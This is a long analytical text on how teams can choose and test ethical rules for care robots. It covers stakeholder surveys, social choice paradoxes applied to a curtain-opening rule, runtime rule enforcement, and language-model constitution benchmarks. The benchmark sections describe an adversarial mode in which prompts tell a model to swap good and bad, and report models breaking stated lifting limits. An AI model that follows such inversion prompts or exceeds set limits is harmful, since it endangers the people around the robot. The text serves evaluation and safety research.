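These respondents found repeating the request very acceptable, but repeated persuasion divided the ethicists in Anderson and Anderson's test more than anything else. A team that consulted only one of these groups would misjudge how controversial the rule is.

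### What the public and AI practitioners put first

Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022), in *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, asked people about values directly. They surveyed 743 people representative of the US population, 755 crowdworkers and 175 people who work on AI, and analysed 516, 607 and 140 responses, respectively, after attention checks. The survey concerned software for medical prediction, bank loans, advertising and film recommendations, not robots.

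Participants first chose the five values they considered most important from a list of 12. In the representative sample, 76% chose safety, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers gave similar answers, which offers some reassurance about surveys like Vanderelst and Willems's. Practitioners chose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

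When participants rated values one at a time, they called most of them very or extremely important. Such ratings don't help a team decide which value should give way, so Jakesch and colleagues also asked about conflicts:

| Conflict | What most people put first |
|---|---|
| safety or autonomy | safety |
| safety or transparency | safety |
| privacy or performance | privacy |
| privacy or fairness | privacy |
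| performance or fairness | the public split almost equally; practitioners leaned towards fairness |

The choice between performance and fairness also depended on the system. Across the three groups, people tended to favour performance for medical prediction and film recommendations, and fairness for loans and advertising.

Practitioners also rated the values as less important on average. About 15% of that difference arose because the practitioner sample contained fewer women and black respondents, who gave higher ratings. Practitioners were also more often liberal, which explained about 27% of the difference over fairness. The practitioner sample may not be representative, because most of its members answered an open call on Twitter.

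Jakesch and colleagues varied the order of the questions and reversed the two sides of each conflict for some participants. They also replaced "non-maleficence" and "beneficence" with "safety" and "social good" because people in pilot studies had trouble understanding the original terms. A robot team may need to do the same, but should check that the simpler words still mean what its tags mean.

The preference for safety over autonomy is little evidence that a robot should refuse to open the curtains for an undressed user. The question was about limiting people's choices to reduce "risks and potential harms", and a respondent could have been thinking of a wrong diagnosis.

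### What newer studies add

The 2025 and 2026 studies are much smaller, but their participants answered questions about a particular robot in a place they know. Their answers are harder to summarise as a ranking because they change from one task to the next. Zhong and Schmiedel's participants all agreed that residents may refuse therapy, but caregivers worried about falls when residents wanted to walk back to their rooms alone, and one said safety must come first. The abstract question in Jakesch and colleagues' survey would not have revealed this difference.

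Asking people for their reasons also revealed disagreement behind the consensus on therapy. Every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to persuade someone before accepting a refusal. Residents associated respect with being free to decide for themselves, but two of the three relatives thought the robot should show some authority, as long as it was polite. If the researchers had only asked people to rank "respect", they might have concluded that the groups agreed.

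In the dementia interviews by Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 12 of the 14 participants were open to a robot that supports people without correcting them. Ten wanted it to alert a carer in some cases, such as when safety was at risk. Carers also described deliberately doing nothing, or not telling the truth, to avoid distressing someone. This practice would be hard to write as a rule for a robot that is supposed to be transparent, and a list of values would probably not have revealed it.

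These studies also have weaknesses. Zhong and Schmiedel spoke to five residents of one home and warn that people elsewhere may have different priorities. Researchers also have to interpret what participants tell them. For the walk back from therapy, Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot negotiate with the resident, then accept the decision and notify staff. This is sensible, but it is their own judgement, since their participants had not settled the conflict.

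### From "most people prefer it" to "it is right"

Suppose 60 out of 100 people say that the robot should refuse a calm, undressed user. Jakesch and colleagues warn that an "ought" does not follow from such an "is", and that consensus alone may not justify a requirement in a particular setting. To conclude that refusing is right, we need a further premise, such as that the 60 people understand the effects of refusing and have judged them without bias. That premise is often false. Respondents may not realise how humiliating a refusal can be, or they may assume that old people's wishes matter less.

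Vanderelst and Willems defend surveys by arguing that human ethical rules emerge in much the same way, when a group settles on the behaviour it finds acceptable. They think this gives robot rules legitimacy. This is a reasonable account of where norms come from, but a group's agreement on a norm doesn't show that the norm is right, because groups have agreed on cruel norms too.

A better defence is that a fair procedure can justify a choice without proving it correct. If two flatmates toss a coin for the larger room, the winner doesn't deserve it more, but the loser has no grounds for complaint. Similarly, a team with several defensible rules has to choose one, and letting the people affected decide on equal terms is fairer than leaving it to the chief engineer. Those who lose can accept the result even if they still think it's mistaken.

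I think this defence works only within limits, and the team has to set most of them before it asks anyone. The options must all be acceptable already. If refusing a highly distressed person is a severe harm, a vote for candidate 2 doesn't make it less severe. The people affected must also have had a real chance to take part, so a consultation on dementia care that includes nobody with dementia can supply facts but not much legitimacy. The team also has to decide whose views count, for instance whether a neighbour should have as much say as the user. A vote can't settle that, because the team would first have to decide who could vote.

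A vote also makes more sense for rules that have to be the same for everyone. One resident in the Swiss nursing home was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to ask permission first. A majority decision would needlessly let one of them down, because the robot can follow a different rule at each door. Similarly, if a clear-headed adult wants the curtains open at home, the views of 60 strangers are a poor reason to refuse. The team could let users choose between candidates 1 and 4 when the robot arrives, and use the survey to set the default for those who don't choose.

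Users who can't make that choice still need a rule, and so do people whose choice affects a neighbour. Jakesch and colleagues suggest asking practitioners to justify going against a widely held preference, and the team can do that here. A team that made candidate 1 the default despite the 60 people would have to write down its reasons. One good reason might be that none of the 60 had ever needed help getting dressed.

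## Combining the rankings of people who disagree

Consulting people can leave a team with several rankings that conflict. Suppose three groups have ranked the curtain candidates. Under candidate 1 the robot always obeys, and under candidate 2 it refuses anyone who is undressed. Under candidate 4 it refuses undressed users who are calm, but warns highly distressed ones and then opens the curtains. The team has dropped candidate 3, which lacks the warning. The example uses invented rankings:

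| Group | First | Second | Third | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| users | 1 | 4 | 2 | they want the robot to do as they ask |
| carers | 4 | 2 | 1 | they want to prevent exposure without causing severe distress |
| lawyers | 2 | 1 | 4 | candidate 4 needs emotion recognition |

If the groups have equal standing, the team can compare the candidates in pairs. Users and lawyers prefer candidate 1 over candidate 4, users and carers prefer 4 over 2, and carers and lawyers prefer 2 over 1. Whichever candidate the team picks, two of the three groups prefer one of the others. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains.

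Voting in two rounds would produce a winner, but the winner would depend on the order of the votes. If the groups first choose between candidates 1 and 4, candidate 1 wins and then loses to 2. If they first choose between 4 and 2, candidate 4 wins and then loses to 1. The candidate left out of the first round always wins, so whoever sets the order can decide which rule is chosen.

### Counting points

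The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, gives a candidate points for its place in each person's ranking. With 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, every curtain candidate gets 3 points in total.

Putting candidate 3 back on the ballot breaks the tie. Suppose every group ranks it just below candidate 4, since it is the same rule without the warning. With 3 points for first place and 0 for last, candidate 4 gets 6 points, candidate 1 gets 5, candidate 2 gets 4 and candidate 3 gets 3. Candidate 4 wins even though no group has changed its ranking of the original three. A robot maker that preferred candidate 1 could give it the same advantage by adding a version that obeys after a pointless delay.

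The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. With all four candidates on the ballot, the users could claim to prefer candidate 3 to candidate 4, which would reduce candidate 4's score to 5 and put candidate 1 in a tie for first place. Borda reportedly replied to this objection that his method was for honest people.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions when there are more than two options:

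- It works whatever rankings people submit.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the combined ranking.
- No single voter gets their way on every pair of options regardless of what the others want.
- The order of two options in the combined ranking depends only on how people rank those two.

Pairwise majority voting fails the condition about cycles. The Borda count fails the last condition, which is why candidate 3 could affect the contest between 1 and 4.

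For the curtains, the theorem means that the team can't adopt a formula in advance that will rank the three candidates whatever rankings the groups submit and also meet the other conditions. A consultation can still avoid a cycle. Only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings without ties produce one, so if all combinations were equally likely, the chance of a cycle would be about 6%.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a choice between two candidates. A team that had already set a limit on severe harm would have removed candidate 2, because it makes the robot refuse highly distressed users. Candidate 1 would then beat candidate 4 by two groups to one. The limit decides the result here, which is another reason to set it before consulting anyone.

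### Finding the issue behind the cycle

The curtain candidates fall on a scale from candidate 1, the most obedient, through candidate 4 to candidate 2, the most protective. Each user and carer has a favourite on this scale and likes the other candidates less the further they are from it. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that if an odd number of voters all rank options in this way, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the favourite of the voter in the middle wins.

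The lawyers don't fit the pattern, because they rank the most protective candidate first and the middle one last. They prefer candidates 1 and 2 because neither needs emotion recognition. The cycle therefore comes from mixing two questions: how protective the robot should be and whether it should read emotions.

The team could try to answer the question about emotions separately, for example by replacing the distress detector with a button that upset users can press. If that satisfied the lawyers, they might rank the candidates 2, 4, 1, and candidate 4 would beat each of the others two groups to one. But some distressed users wouldn't manage to press the button, and some calm users would press it to get their way.

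Discussion can help separate such questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's rankings closer to Black's pattern. Townsend and colleagues think dialogue makes the procedure legitimate, but they warn that it can also expose deeper disagreement than people expected. The carers, for example, might discover that they dislike emotion recognition too.

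### Strengths of preference

Rankings don't show how much people prefer one candidate to another. The team could ask for grades instead and choose the candidate with the best middle grade. These invented grades match the original rankings:

| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| users | excellent | terrible | good |
| carers | poor | acceptable | excellent |
| lawyers | acceptable | good | poor |
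| middle grade | acceptable | acceptable | good |

Candidate 4 wins. With an odd number of voters, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades.

However, the grades have to mean the same thing to everyone. Suppose the users grade generously, calling "good" what the other groups call "acceptable". If the team corrects for this by lowering the users' grades one step, leaving "terrible" unchanged, all three candidates have a middle grade of "acceptable" and tie again. When people's standards may differ greatly, grades contain no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies again.

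Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences with numbers, instead of only ranking the options, isn't enough to escape the impossibility. The method also has to compare strengths between people, so the team would have to decide how much legal unease equals a user's annoyance at being refused.

### Averaging weights or averaging rankings

The team could instead ask each group how much weight it gives to each value, average the weights, and score the candidates with those averages. This can produce a different winner than averaging the rankings.

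The earlier tag table needs another column first. No weights on its four values, unless some are negative, can reproduce the lawyers' ranking, because none of those values covers their objection to emotion recognition. Suppose the team adds "freedom from emotion monitoring" and gives candidate 4 a tag of −2 for it in every situation and the other two candidates 0. As before, 10% of the requests from undressed users come from highly distressed people. With these invented weights, each group's scores match its ranking:

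| | Autonomy | Psychological health | Privacy | Explainability | Freedom from monitoring | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| users | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.3 | −2.2 | −1.2 |
| carers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| lawyers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1.7 | 1.8 | −2.0 |
| average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.67 | 1 | 0.67 | −0.37 | 0.47 | −0.40 |

Averaging the rankings gives a three-way tie because every candidate averages second place, but averaging the weights makes candidate 2 the clear winner. The carers prefer 4 to 2 by only 0.2 points, while the lawyers prefer 2 to 4 by 3.8, and a ranking doesn't record how strong each preference is. Rescaling each group's weights to the same total still leaves candidate 2 ahead.

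But candidate 2 is the only one of the three that fails the limit on severe harm. As with the earlier scores, the average hides this harm partly because highly distressed users make only one request in ten. Averaging also lets the approval of carers and lawyers outweigh the objections of the users, who rank the rule last and would have to live with it.

Averaging within a group can hide a minority too. Suppose 90 out of 100 users don't mind being refused, but the other 10 panic because they were once locked in a room. If the taggers score these reactions as 0 and −3, the average is −0.3, which is closer to no harm than to low harm. The team should check the limit on severe harm separately for such people before averaging, and publish the worst result alongside the average. It also has to identify these people, which it can't do with a survey that collects only rankings.

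### Options that nobody can improve on

A team can keep a separate score for each party instead of averaging across them. *Identifying and Quantifying Trade-offs in Multi-Stakeholder Risk Evaluation* (Mollaeefar and Ranise, 2022) does this for the data-protection assessments that the GDPR requires. Its method looks for Pareto-optimal options, in which no change would reduce one party's risk without increasing another's.

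One example is HCare, software that connects patients with health services. It faces five threats, such as unauthorised access to data, and the company can adopt each of 25 protective measures fully, in part or not at all. For each party, someone rates how harmful each threat would be. The patient's rating gives 40% of the weight to health and the rest to social situation, freedom and money. The company's rating gives 60% to money and 40% to reputation.

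The tool compared 57,600 possible solutions and found that one was best for both parties, with a remaining risk of 0.2260 for the patient and 0.4168 for the company. The example therefore contained no trade-off between them. Surprisingly, the best solution included no protection against "unlimited data storage", where the company keeps personal data longer than it needs to.

Mollaeefar and Ranise explain that this threat had a low harm rating for patients, and suggest raising the rating and running the tool again. But their formula is also flawed, because it converts the remaining threats into shares of a fixed total, so leaving a mild threat uncontrolled reduces the shares of the serious ones. If the company added nearly complete protection against unlimited storage and changed nothing else, the patient's risk under this formula would rise from 0.23 to 0.49. A team using the method should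 check that adding a protection never raises the calculated risk.

Trade-offs appeared only when Mollaeefar and Ranise assumed that the parties would accept some risk, and excluded solutions below 0.45 for the patient or 0.55 for the company. Six Pareto-optimal solutions remained. The method provides no way to choose among them, so a person still has to pick one.

The curtain case is harder to narrow down because each of the three candidates is one group's favourite, so replacing any of them would make that group worse off. If everyone wanted the warning, the method would remove only candidate 3. The method also takes no account of the duties people have to each other. An option that is dangerous for patients can be Pareto optimal if making it safer would leave the company even slightly worse off, although the company has a legal duty to protect those patients.

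### Vetoes

If each group can strike out one candidate, the users remove 2, the carers remove 1, the lawyers remove 4, and nothing is left. If only two groups have a veto, their choice of vetoes settles the matter:

| Groups with a veto | Candidate left |
|---|---|
| users and carers | 4 |
| users and lawyers | 1 |
| carers and lawyers | 2 |

Giving out vetoes is therefore almost the same as choosing the rule. Allan Gibbard found a similar problem when he relaxed Arrow's conditions slightly, so that two options could each tie with a third without tying with each other. The only additional methods this allowed were ones that give every member of some ruling group a veto. If users, carers and lawyers all belonged to that group, no curtain candidate would rank above any other.

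A veto works better if its holder can use it only on stated grounds. The lawyers could block a candidate that breaks the law, and the users could block one that would seriously harm them. If the law allows emotion recognition as long as the robot discloses it, the lawyers would have no grounds to block candidate 4.

One question is whether the lawyers should have an equal vote, since they will neither use the robot nor work beside it. If they only advise, the cycle disappears. Users and carers both prefer 4 to 2, and the remaining disagreement is between 1 and 4.

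### Letting users set the robot

Letting each user choose between candidates 1 and 4, as suggested earlier, would settle that disagreement. The groups would then have to agree only on which settings to offer and which should be the default. Someone who chose candidate 1 could also have the emotion recognition turned off.

The team would have to screen and test every setting, which is feasible for a short list but harder if the robot learns each user's preferences during use. Calinescu and colleagues list this adaptation as an open problem, because the robot must change its behaviour without losing the guarantees that engineers established during development.

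There is also a theoretical drawback. Sen proved that no method can always respect both unanimous preferences and each person's control over their own affairs. Suppose Ann wants her own curtains closed while she is undressed, but cares even more about keeping Ben's closed across the courtyard. Ben wants his opened when he asks, but cares even more about having Ann's open so that she gets some daylight. If each sets their own robot, Ann's curtains stay closed and Ben's are opened, although both would prefer Ann's open and Ben's closed. It still seems right to let them keep their own settings, because neither has much claim to decide what happens at the other's window.

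### Who decides when disagreement remains

Someone still has to choose the voting method, the limits and the settings on offer. Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, argue that developers and standards bodies have no democratic mandate for such choices. They were discussing the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, not the version adopted in 2024. In their view, the proposal left these organisations to decide much of what protecting a right involves and how much risk to it is acceptable. Evidence about doses and illness can help regulators set a workplace limit for a chemical, but no measurement shows how much loss of privacy people should accept.

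Orwat and colleagues object to letting developers make these choices, because developers would weigh other people's rights against their own profits, whereas a court would ask whether a restriction serves the public interest. They object to standards bodies because these don't represent society, favor participants with more resources, and have little experience of interpreting rights. The stakes are high because a single decision about software can affect a large part of the population. Orwat and colleagues want legislators to make the main choices after public debate. Courts are a weaker alternative, because somebody has to sue first and a ruling may not apply to other situations.

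This argument is convincing for limits. Candidate 1 is cheaper to build, so the manufacturer shouldn't decide alone how much exposure is acceptable. The argument is weaker for detailed rules, because parliaments are unlikely to debate rules about curtains, and Orwat and colleagues themselves say that one interpretation of a value may not suit every setting. A democratic majority can also neglect a small minority, such as people who need help getting dressed. Legislators could reasonably decide whether home robots may read emotions and which harms no robot may cause, and leave the choice among lawful rules to the people who live with the robots.

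Calinescu and colleagues also allow for cancelling the robot. Possible grounds include disagreement among stakeholders, technical or financial obstacles, and the loss of too many useful functions. They call cancellation on any of these grounds positive, because it may reveal gaps in regulation or technology and prevents the release of a robot that could violate people's norms.

Cancelling makes sense if the groups disagree about whether any version is acceptable. If every version broke the law, a two-to-one majority wouldn't make any of them lawful. But the three curtain groups disagree only about which version is best. If all three would rank "no robot" fourth, cancelling would give everyone their last choice, and unlike in Ann and Ben's case, it wouldn't protect anyone's control over their own affairs. It would also give any group that did want to stop the project a reason to keep disagreeing.

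The team should therefore include "no robot" in the rankings from the start. A group that ranks it above candidate 4 would rather have no robot than one that follows candidate 4, which is a much stronger objection than preferring another rule.

The process that Calinescu and colleagues propose also lets the team go back and remove a capability that causes problems, instead of cancelling the whole robot. If the robot could no longer control the curtains, it could still help people dress, and a user with a carer in the house would lose little. A user who lives alone and can't reach the window would have to wait for a visitor to open or close the curtains.

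## Testing candidate rule sets in simulation, on robots and against benchmarks

After choosing a candidate rule, a team still has only predictions about how it will affect people. The tags and formal checks both rely on the robot recognising each situation correctly. A test can show how the rule works when sensors make mistakes and people do things nobody planned for.

### What a faulty distress detector does to candidate 4

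Under candidate 4, the robot refuses an undressed user who is calm, but warns a highly distressed one and then opens the curtains. Suppose its detector misses 20% of highly distressed users and raises a false alarm for 10% of calm ones. These rates are invented. If 10% of requests from undressed users again come from highly distressed people, 1,000 such requests turn out like this:

| The user is | Requests | Robot warns, then opens | Robot refuses and explains |
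|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 900 | 90 (false alarms) | 810 |
| highly distressed | 100 | 80 | 20 (missed) |
| total | 1,000 | 170 | 830 |

More than half of the openings are for calm users, whom the rule is supposed to keep out of view. A laboratory trial could easily miss this, because if half the volunteers were distressed, only one opening in nine would be a false alarm with the same detector.

The 20 missed cases are more serious, because refusing a highly distressed user is the severe harm that counted against candidate 2. A limit that allows no severe harm would now exclude candidate 4 as well. If the team finds that too strict, it has to decide how often it would accept such a harm, preferably before it sees the test results.

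With equal weights, the problem lowers candidate 4's weighted score only from 0.40 to 0.37, provided the warning is worth +1 to calm users too. In that case the false alarms raise the score, because the tags then rate warning and opening 1 point above refusing. If the warning is worth nothing to calm users, candidate 4 scores 0.28 and candidate 1, which needs no detector, leads with 0.30.

Engineers can reduce the misses by making the detector more sensitive, but this causes more false alarms. If the misses fall to 5% and the false alarms rise to 30%, the robot refuses 5 distressed users instead of 20 and exposes 270 calm users instead of 90. Setting the detector's sensitivity is therefore a choice between values, and it shouldn't be left to whoever adjusts the software.

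Users may also ask more than once. If the detector's errors were independent, a calm user who asked five times would have a 41% chance of a false alarm opening the curtains. Real errors probably aren't independent. If someone goes quiet when upset, the detector may miss it every time, so the team should check how errors are spread across people as well as how common they are.

Tests also need to include dressed users, although the tag table could leave them out. The four candidates give the same result for these users only if the robot recognizes that they are dressed. If it mistakes a beige top for bare skin, candidates 2, 3 and 4 can make it refuse a fully dressed person and explain that they are undressed.

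### A medicine robot with adjustable values

Simulation can show what a rule leads to over a series of exchanges. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulated robot that reminds an older resident to take medicine. The resident puts off the reminder and then acknowledges it, but the robot observes that they haven't taken the medicine. It can alert a care worker, record the missed dose for a later review, or remind the resident again.

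A rule checker flags any action that breaks one of two rules: obey the resident's instructions, and report a resident who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. The robot also calculates what each action does for autonomy and wellbeing. The autonomy scores are fixed:

| Action | Autonomy |
|---|---|
| obey an instruction | 1 |
| only record the missed dose | 0.5 |
| remind again | −0.1 × number of follow-ups |
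| disobey an instruction, or alert the care worker | −0.7 |
| physically restrain the resident | −1 |

The wellbeing score depends on the medicine and on how many doses the resident has missed in a row. The formula uses a gamma distribution, a skewed curve of possible outcomes, and takes the most likely value. Recording a first missed painkiller scores about −0.5, a third in a row about −0.75, and a first missed dose of insulin about −0.95. Alerting the care worker has the same score, but positive. The researchers chose these formulas, so the scores reflect assumptions about wellbeing and were not measured.

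The robot also consults a store of cases that an experienced care practitioner has judged. It breaks a rule only if similar cases support doing so and its "character" allows it. The character consists of three settings, for autonomy, wellbeing and willingness to take risks. Ramanayake and Nallur compared four characters across three kinds of medicine, with either zero or two doses already missed. The simulated resident never took the medicine.

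All four robots alerted the care worker at once about insulin, and about blood pressure medicine after two missed doses. Even the robots that favoured autonomy did so, because the practitioner's judgements supported reporting. With a first missed dose of blood pressure medicine, only the robot that favoured wellbeing alerted at once. The settings made the most difference for a painkiller:

| Robot's character | No doses missed before | Two doses missed before |
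|---|---|---|
| favours autonomy, avoids risk | keeps reminding | keeps reminding |
| favours autonomy, accepts risk | reminds twice more, then records | reminds once more, then records |
| moderate on all three settings | reminds twice more, then records | keeps reminding |
| favours wellbeing, accepts risk | reminds once more, then alerts | alerts at once |

After two missed doses of a painkiller, the moderate robot rejected recording because it was bad for wellbeing and alerting because it was bad for autonomy, which left only another reminder. The result was indefinite reminders, which nobody would write as a rule. Tagging one reminder at a time would probably not have revealed this, since each reminder is a small intrusion.

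Two ethicists rated the robots' behaviour on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings averaged 4.1, and the only one below 3 was for the moderate robot's endless reminders. But the ethicists were asked to take each robot's character into account. When all four robots responded identically to two missed doses of blood pressure medicine, one ethicist's ratings ranged from 3 to 5 because that ethicist expected the robots that favoured autonomy to overrule the expert. The ratings therefore partly measure whether a robot acted in character rather than whether it acted well.

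The simulation also assumed that the robot's sensors could accurately detect whether the resident had taken the medicine, and that the resident never got annoyed. Ramanayake and Nallur describe the set-up as deliberately simplified and unsuitable for real use.

### Enforcing rules on a running robot

De Sanctis and colleagues built SLEEC@run.time, a system that runs alongside a robot's planning software and makes the robot follow SLEEC rules while it works. One component turns sensor readings into conditions, so that a room at 26°C or above counts as too warm. Another works out what the rules then require, and a third turns those requirements into tasks, which the robot carries out before anything else it had planned. Engineers can replace the rules without changing the rest of the robot, which would make it easy to compare the curtain candidates on the same machine.

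Four academics who had published on SLEEC methods reviewed the nine rules for the diabetes rehabilitation robot. The researchers interviewed them one at a time, revising the rules between interviews. The experts generally found the rules correct, but some of their changes affected what the robot does. For example, if a patient wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm, the robot now asks permission to keep it open.

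They also disagreed about a clause that stops the robot from sharing a patient's data without consent. Two of them thought it protected autonomy, while another considered it a legal requirement that did nothing for autonomy. The researchers adopted the second view. No patients or nurses took part in the review, so it provides little evidence about whether the rules suit the people who would live with them.

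To check that the software enforced the rules correctly, the researchers generated 750 random combinations of conditions and worked out what the rules required in each. The software gave the expected answer every time. This is good evidence that it applies the rules as written, but it received the conditions directly, so the test did not cover sensor errors.

The test also used the rules themselves as the standard of correct behaviour. Under the exercise rule, the robot alerts the nurse only after it has tried encouragement. Suppose a patient finishes every repetition, so no encouragement is due, and then stops because of an injury. Under the formula, the robot would show the next exercise, and this kind of test would count that as a success.

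Enforcing the rules added an average delay of 76 milliseconds, and 99% of the delays were at most 93 milliseconds. Working out the obligations took less than 2 milliseconds of this. That time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses, but was still only about 15 milliseconds for 40 rules with two clauses each. Speed is therefore unlikely to be a problem for the dressing robot's 31 rules. But the rules ran on a powerful workstation connected to a small wheeled robot by Wi-Fi, so a team should also test them on a slower onboard computer and with a lost connection.

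The researchers then tried the exercise rule on ARI, a humanoid robot. ARI displayed the exercises and asked the user how to continue, as the rule required. The prototype doesn't yet implement time limits, so it can't enforce a rule like the home-care robot's four-minute deadline for calling support. The trial showed that the system can control a real robot, but the researchers didn't measure the effects on patients.

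### Robots that read their rules

Engineers can give a robot controlled by a language model a list of rules in plain English, called a constitution. They include it in the model's prompt, the text the model receives with each request. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared 339 constitutions in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025).

The researchers generated many of the constitutions from images of ordinary homes and offices. They had a model suggest a change that would make the scene risky, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. One such rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

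The researchers combined these rules by choosing them at random, summarising them, or adding them one at a time and leaving out any that overlapped or raised ethical conflicts. They also had a model "amend" some constitutions by imagining a case in which a rule fails and rewriting the rule to cover it, up to ten times. This resembles how Townsend and colleagues' participants add defeaters, except that no stakeholders take part. For comparison, the researchers included constitutions written by people, such as Asimov's laws.

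They tested the constitutions on the ASIMOV benchmark, which contains questions based on images, hospital injury reports and dilemmas. The evaluation set has 2,273 instructions, and people labelled 1,140 of them as desirable or undesirable. A model with a constitution had to decide whether each instruction violated it. A model without one had to decide whether the instruction was undesirable. In a second, adversarial mode, the prompt told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, as percentages of agreement with the labels:

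| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversarial mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| "You Decide" (one line) | 76.1 | 29.9 | 53.0 |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| 128 rules from science fiction | 83.9 | 79.6 | 81.7 |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3% is an average of the two modes. In normal use, the constitution with the highest average raised agreement by only 4.1 percentage points, from 83.6% to 87.7%. Even some of this gain may be luck, because the researchers picked that constitution from 339 candidates using the same questions that measured the gain.

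The change of question makes the comparison harder to interpret. Sermanet and colleagues think it disadvantages the model without a constitution, because whether something is undesirable is more ambiguous than whether it breaks a rule. The result for "You Decide" suggests the opposite, since that constitution presumably leaves the judgement to the model, as having no constitution does, yet it scored 7.5 points lower in normal mode.

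The larger gains were in adversarial mode, where long and specific constitutions did best. This matters if someone might tamper with the robot, but it doesn't show that long constitutions settle value conflicts better. The winning constitution is about 298,000 characters long, or roughly 50,000 words. Few stakeholders would read it, and fewer would notice a bad clause.

The effect of a constitution can also depend on the model. On the injury questions, Asimov's laws lowered Gemini's agreement from 89.7% to 87.6% but raised GPT-4 Turbo's from 90.6% to 92.0%. These differences may be noise, because they are small and people labelled only 163 of the injury answers.

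In live demonstrations, the model mistakenly objected to cutting a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. The researchers conclude that a constitution needs a model with enough common sense to interpret it.

### Rules from science fiction

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used stories instead of pictures in *SciFi-Benchmark*. They had a language model recall decisions that robots and AI systems made in 824 works, including novels, films and scientific books. The model then generated 9,056 questions, 53,384 possible answers and more than 13,000 rules.

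Three people labelled 264 answers to 51 questions. The main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed, again with Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversarial mode |
|---|---|---|
| none | 79.4 | 23.3 |
| "Do what's best for humanity" | 91.0 | 44.4 |
| Asimov's three laws | 91.0 | 70.9 |
| Asimov's three laws, amended once | 95.8 | 45.0 |
| 128 rules from science fiction, amended ten times | 91.5 | 92.3 |

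The machines in the original stories agreed with the labellers only 21.2% of the time, but stories need something to go wrong.

According to the abstract, generated constitutions raised agreement from 79.4% to 95.8% in normal mode and from 23.3% to 92.3% in adversarial mode, but the two high scores belong to different constitutions. The one that reached 95.8%, an amended version of Asimov's laws, did badly in adversarial mode. On the ASIMOV benchmark, the same kind of amendment reduced the score of Asimov's laws in normal mode from 85.1% to 83.0%. A team that chose a constitution by its score could therefore choose a different one depending on the benchmark.

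Agreement among three people also isn't a good measure of human values. The researchers acknowledge that the pool was small and that the questions with unanimous answers are probably the easier ones. One question is whether a defence system should launch nuclear weapons at major cities. It's reassuring when a model answers this correctly, but users and carers don't typically disagree about questions like this.

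### Newer benchmarks

In September 2025, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues tested later models on a new version of ASIMOV in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*. They used 319 written injury scenarios, 287 generated videos and 164 images paired with a robot's physical limits. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. The models were worse at predicting how an action would change the risk, where the best score was 74%, and at recognising risks in video, where GPT-5's score dropped by 40 points.

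The images come closer to testing rule following. In one example, the instructions set a 20 kg lifting limit for the robot, and the user asks it to point to objects it can handle. The models broke such limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases, depending on the model. More time to reason and training on examples of reasoning about physical limits both improved the results. A curtain rule poses a similar difficulty, because the robot has to connect a word like "undressed" with what its camera shows.

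Google DeepMind added another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, when it released new robot models in July 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says it measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. Asking for help could be useful in the curtains example, since a robot could ask when it isn't sure whether someone is distressed. Parada calls Gemini Robotics ER 2 the company's safest robotics model to date at following safety constraints and responding to people nearby. The announcement gives no scores for this and doesn't compare constitutions, so it doesn't show how much written rules help the new models.

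Two other papers question what such tests cover. *ARC* (2026) argues that ASIMOV-Agentic checks a model's behaviour under test conditions but doesn't settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that rule-following tests and yes-or-no judgements don't adequately show whether a model understands hazards and makes safe decisions. Its benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on single moments and 540 that unfold over time. These tasks still concern physical safety, so they are more likely to reveal a physical hazard, such as a robot dropping a kettle, than a robot overruling its owner.

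### What a high score leaves open

A high score on the constitution benchmarks shows that a model's judgements about which acts are undesirable match the labellers'. This matters because a robot that can't recognise a dangerous instruction shouldn't be in anyone's home. But most of the questions are about harm. Of the 1,140 labels in the first ASIMOV benchmark, only 188 concern dilemmas, and most of those come from science fiction.

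The benchmarks also tend to exclude the cases that matter most for choosing between values. Jindal and colleagues removed scenarios on which their raters disagreed too much, and the main science fiction results are based only on unanimous answers. Filtering for consensus makes sense if the aim is a reliable answer key. But if 60 out of 100 people would have the robot refuse a calm, undressed user, the filter would discard that question, even though the disagreement is the main thing the team needs to know about.

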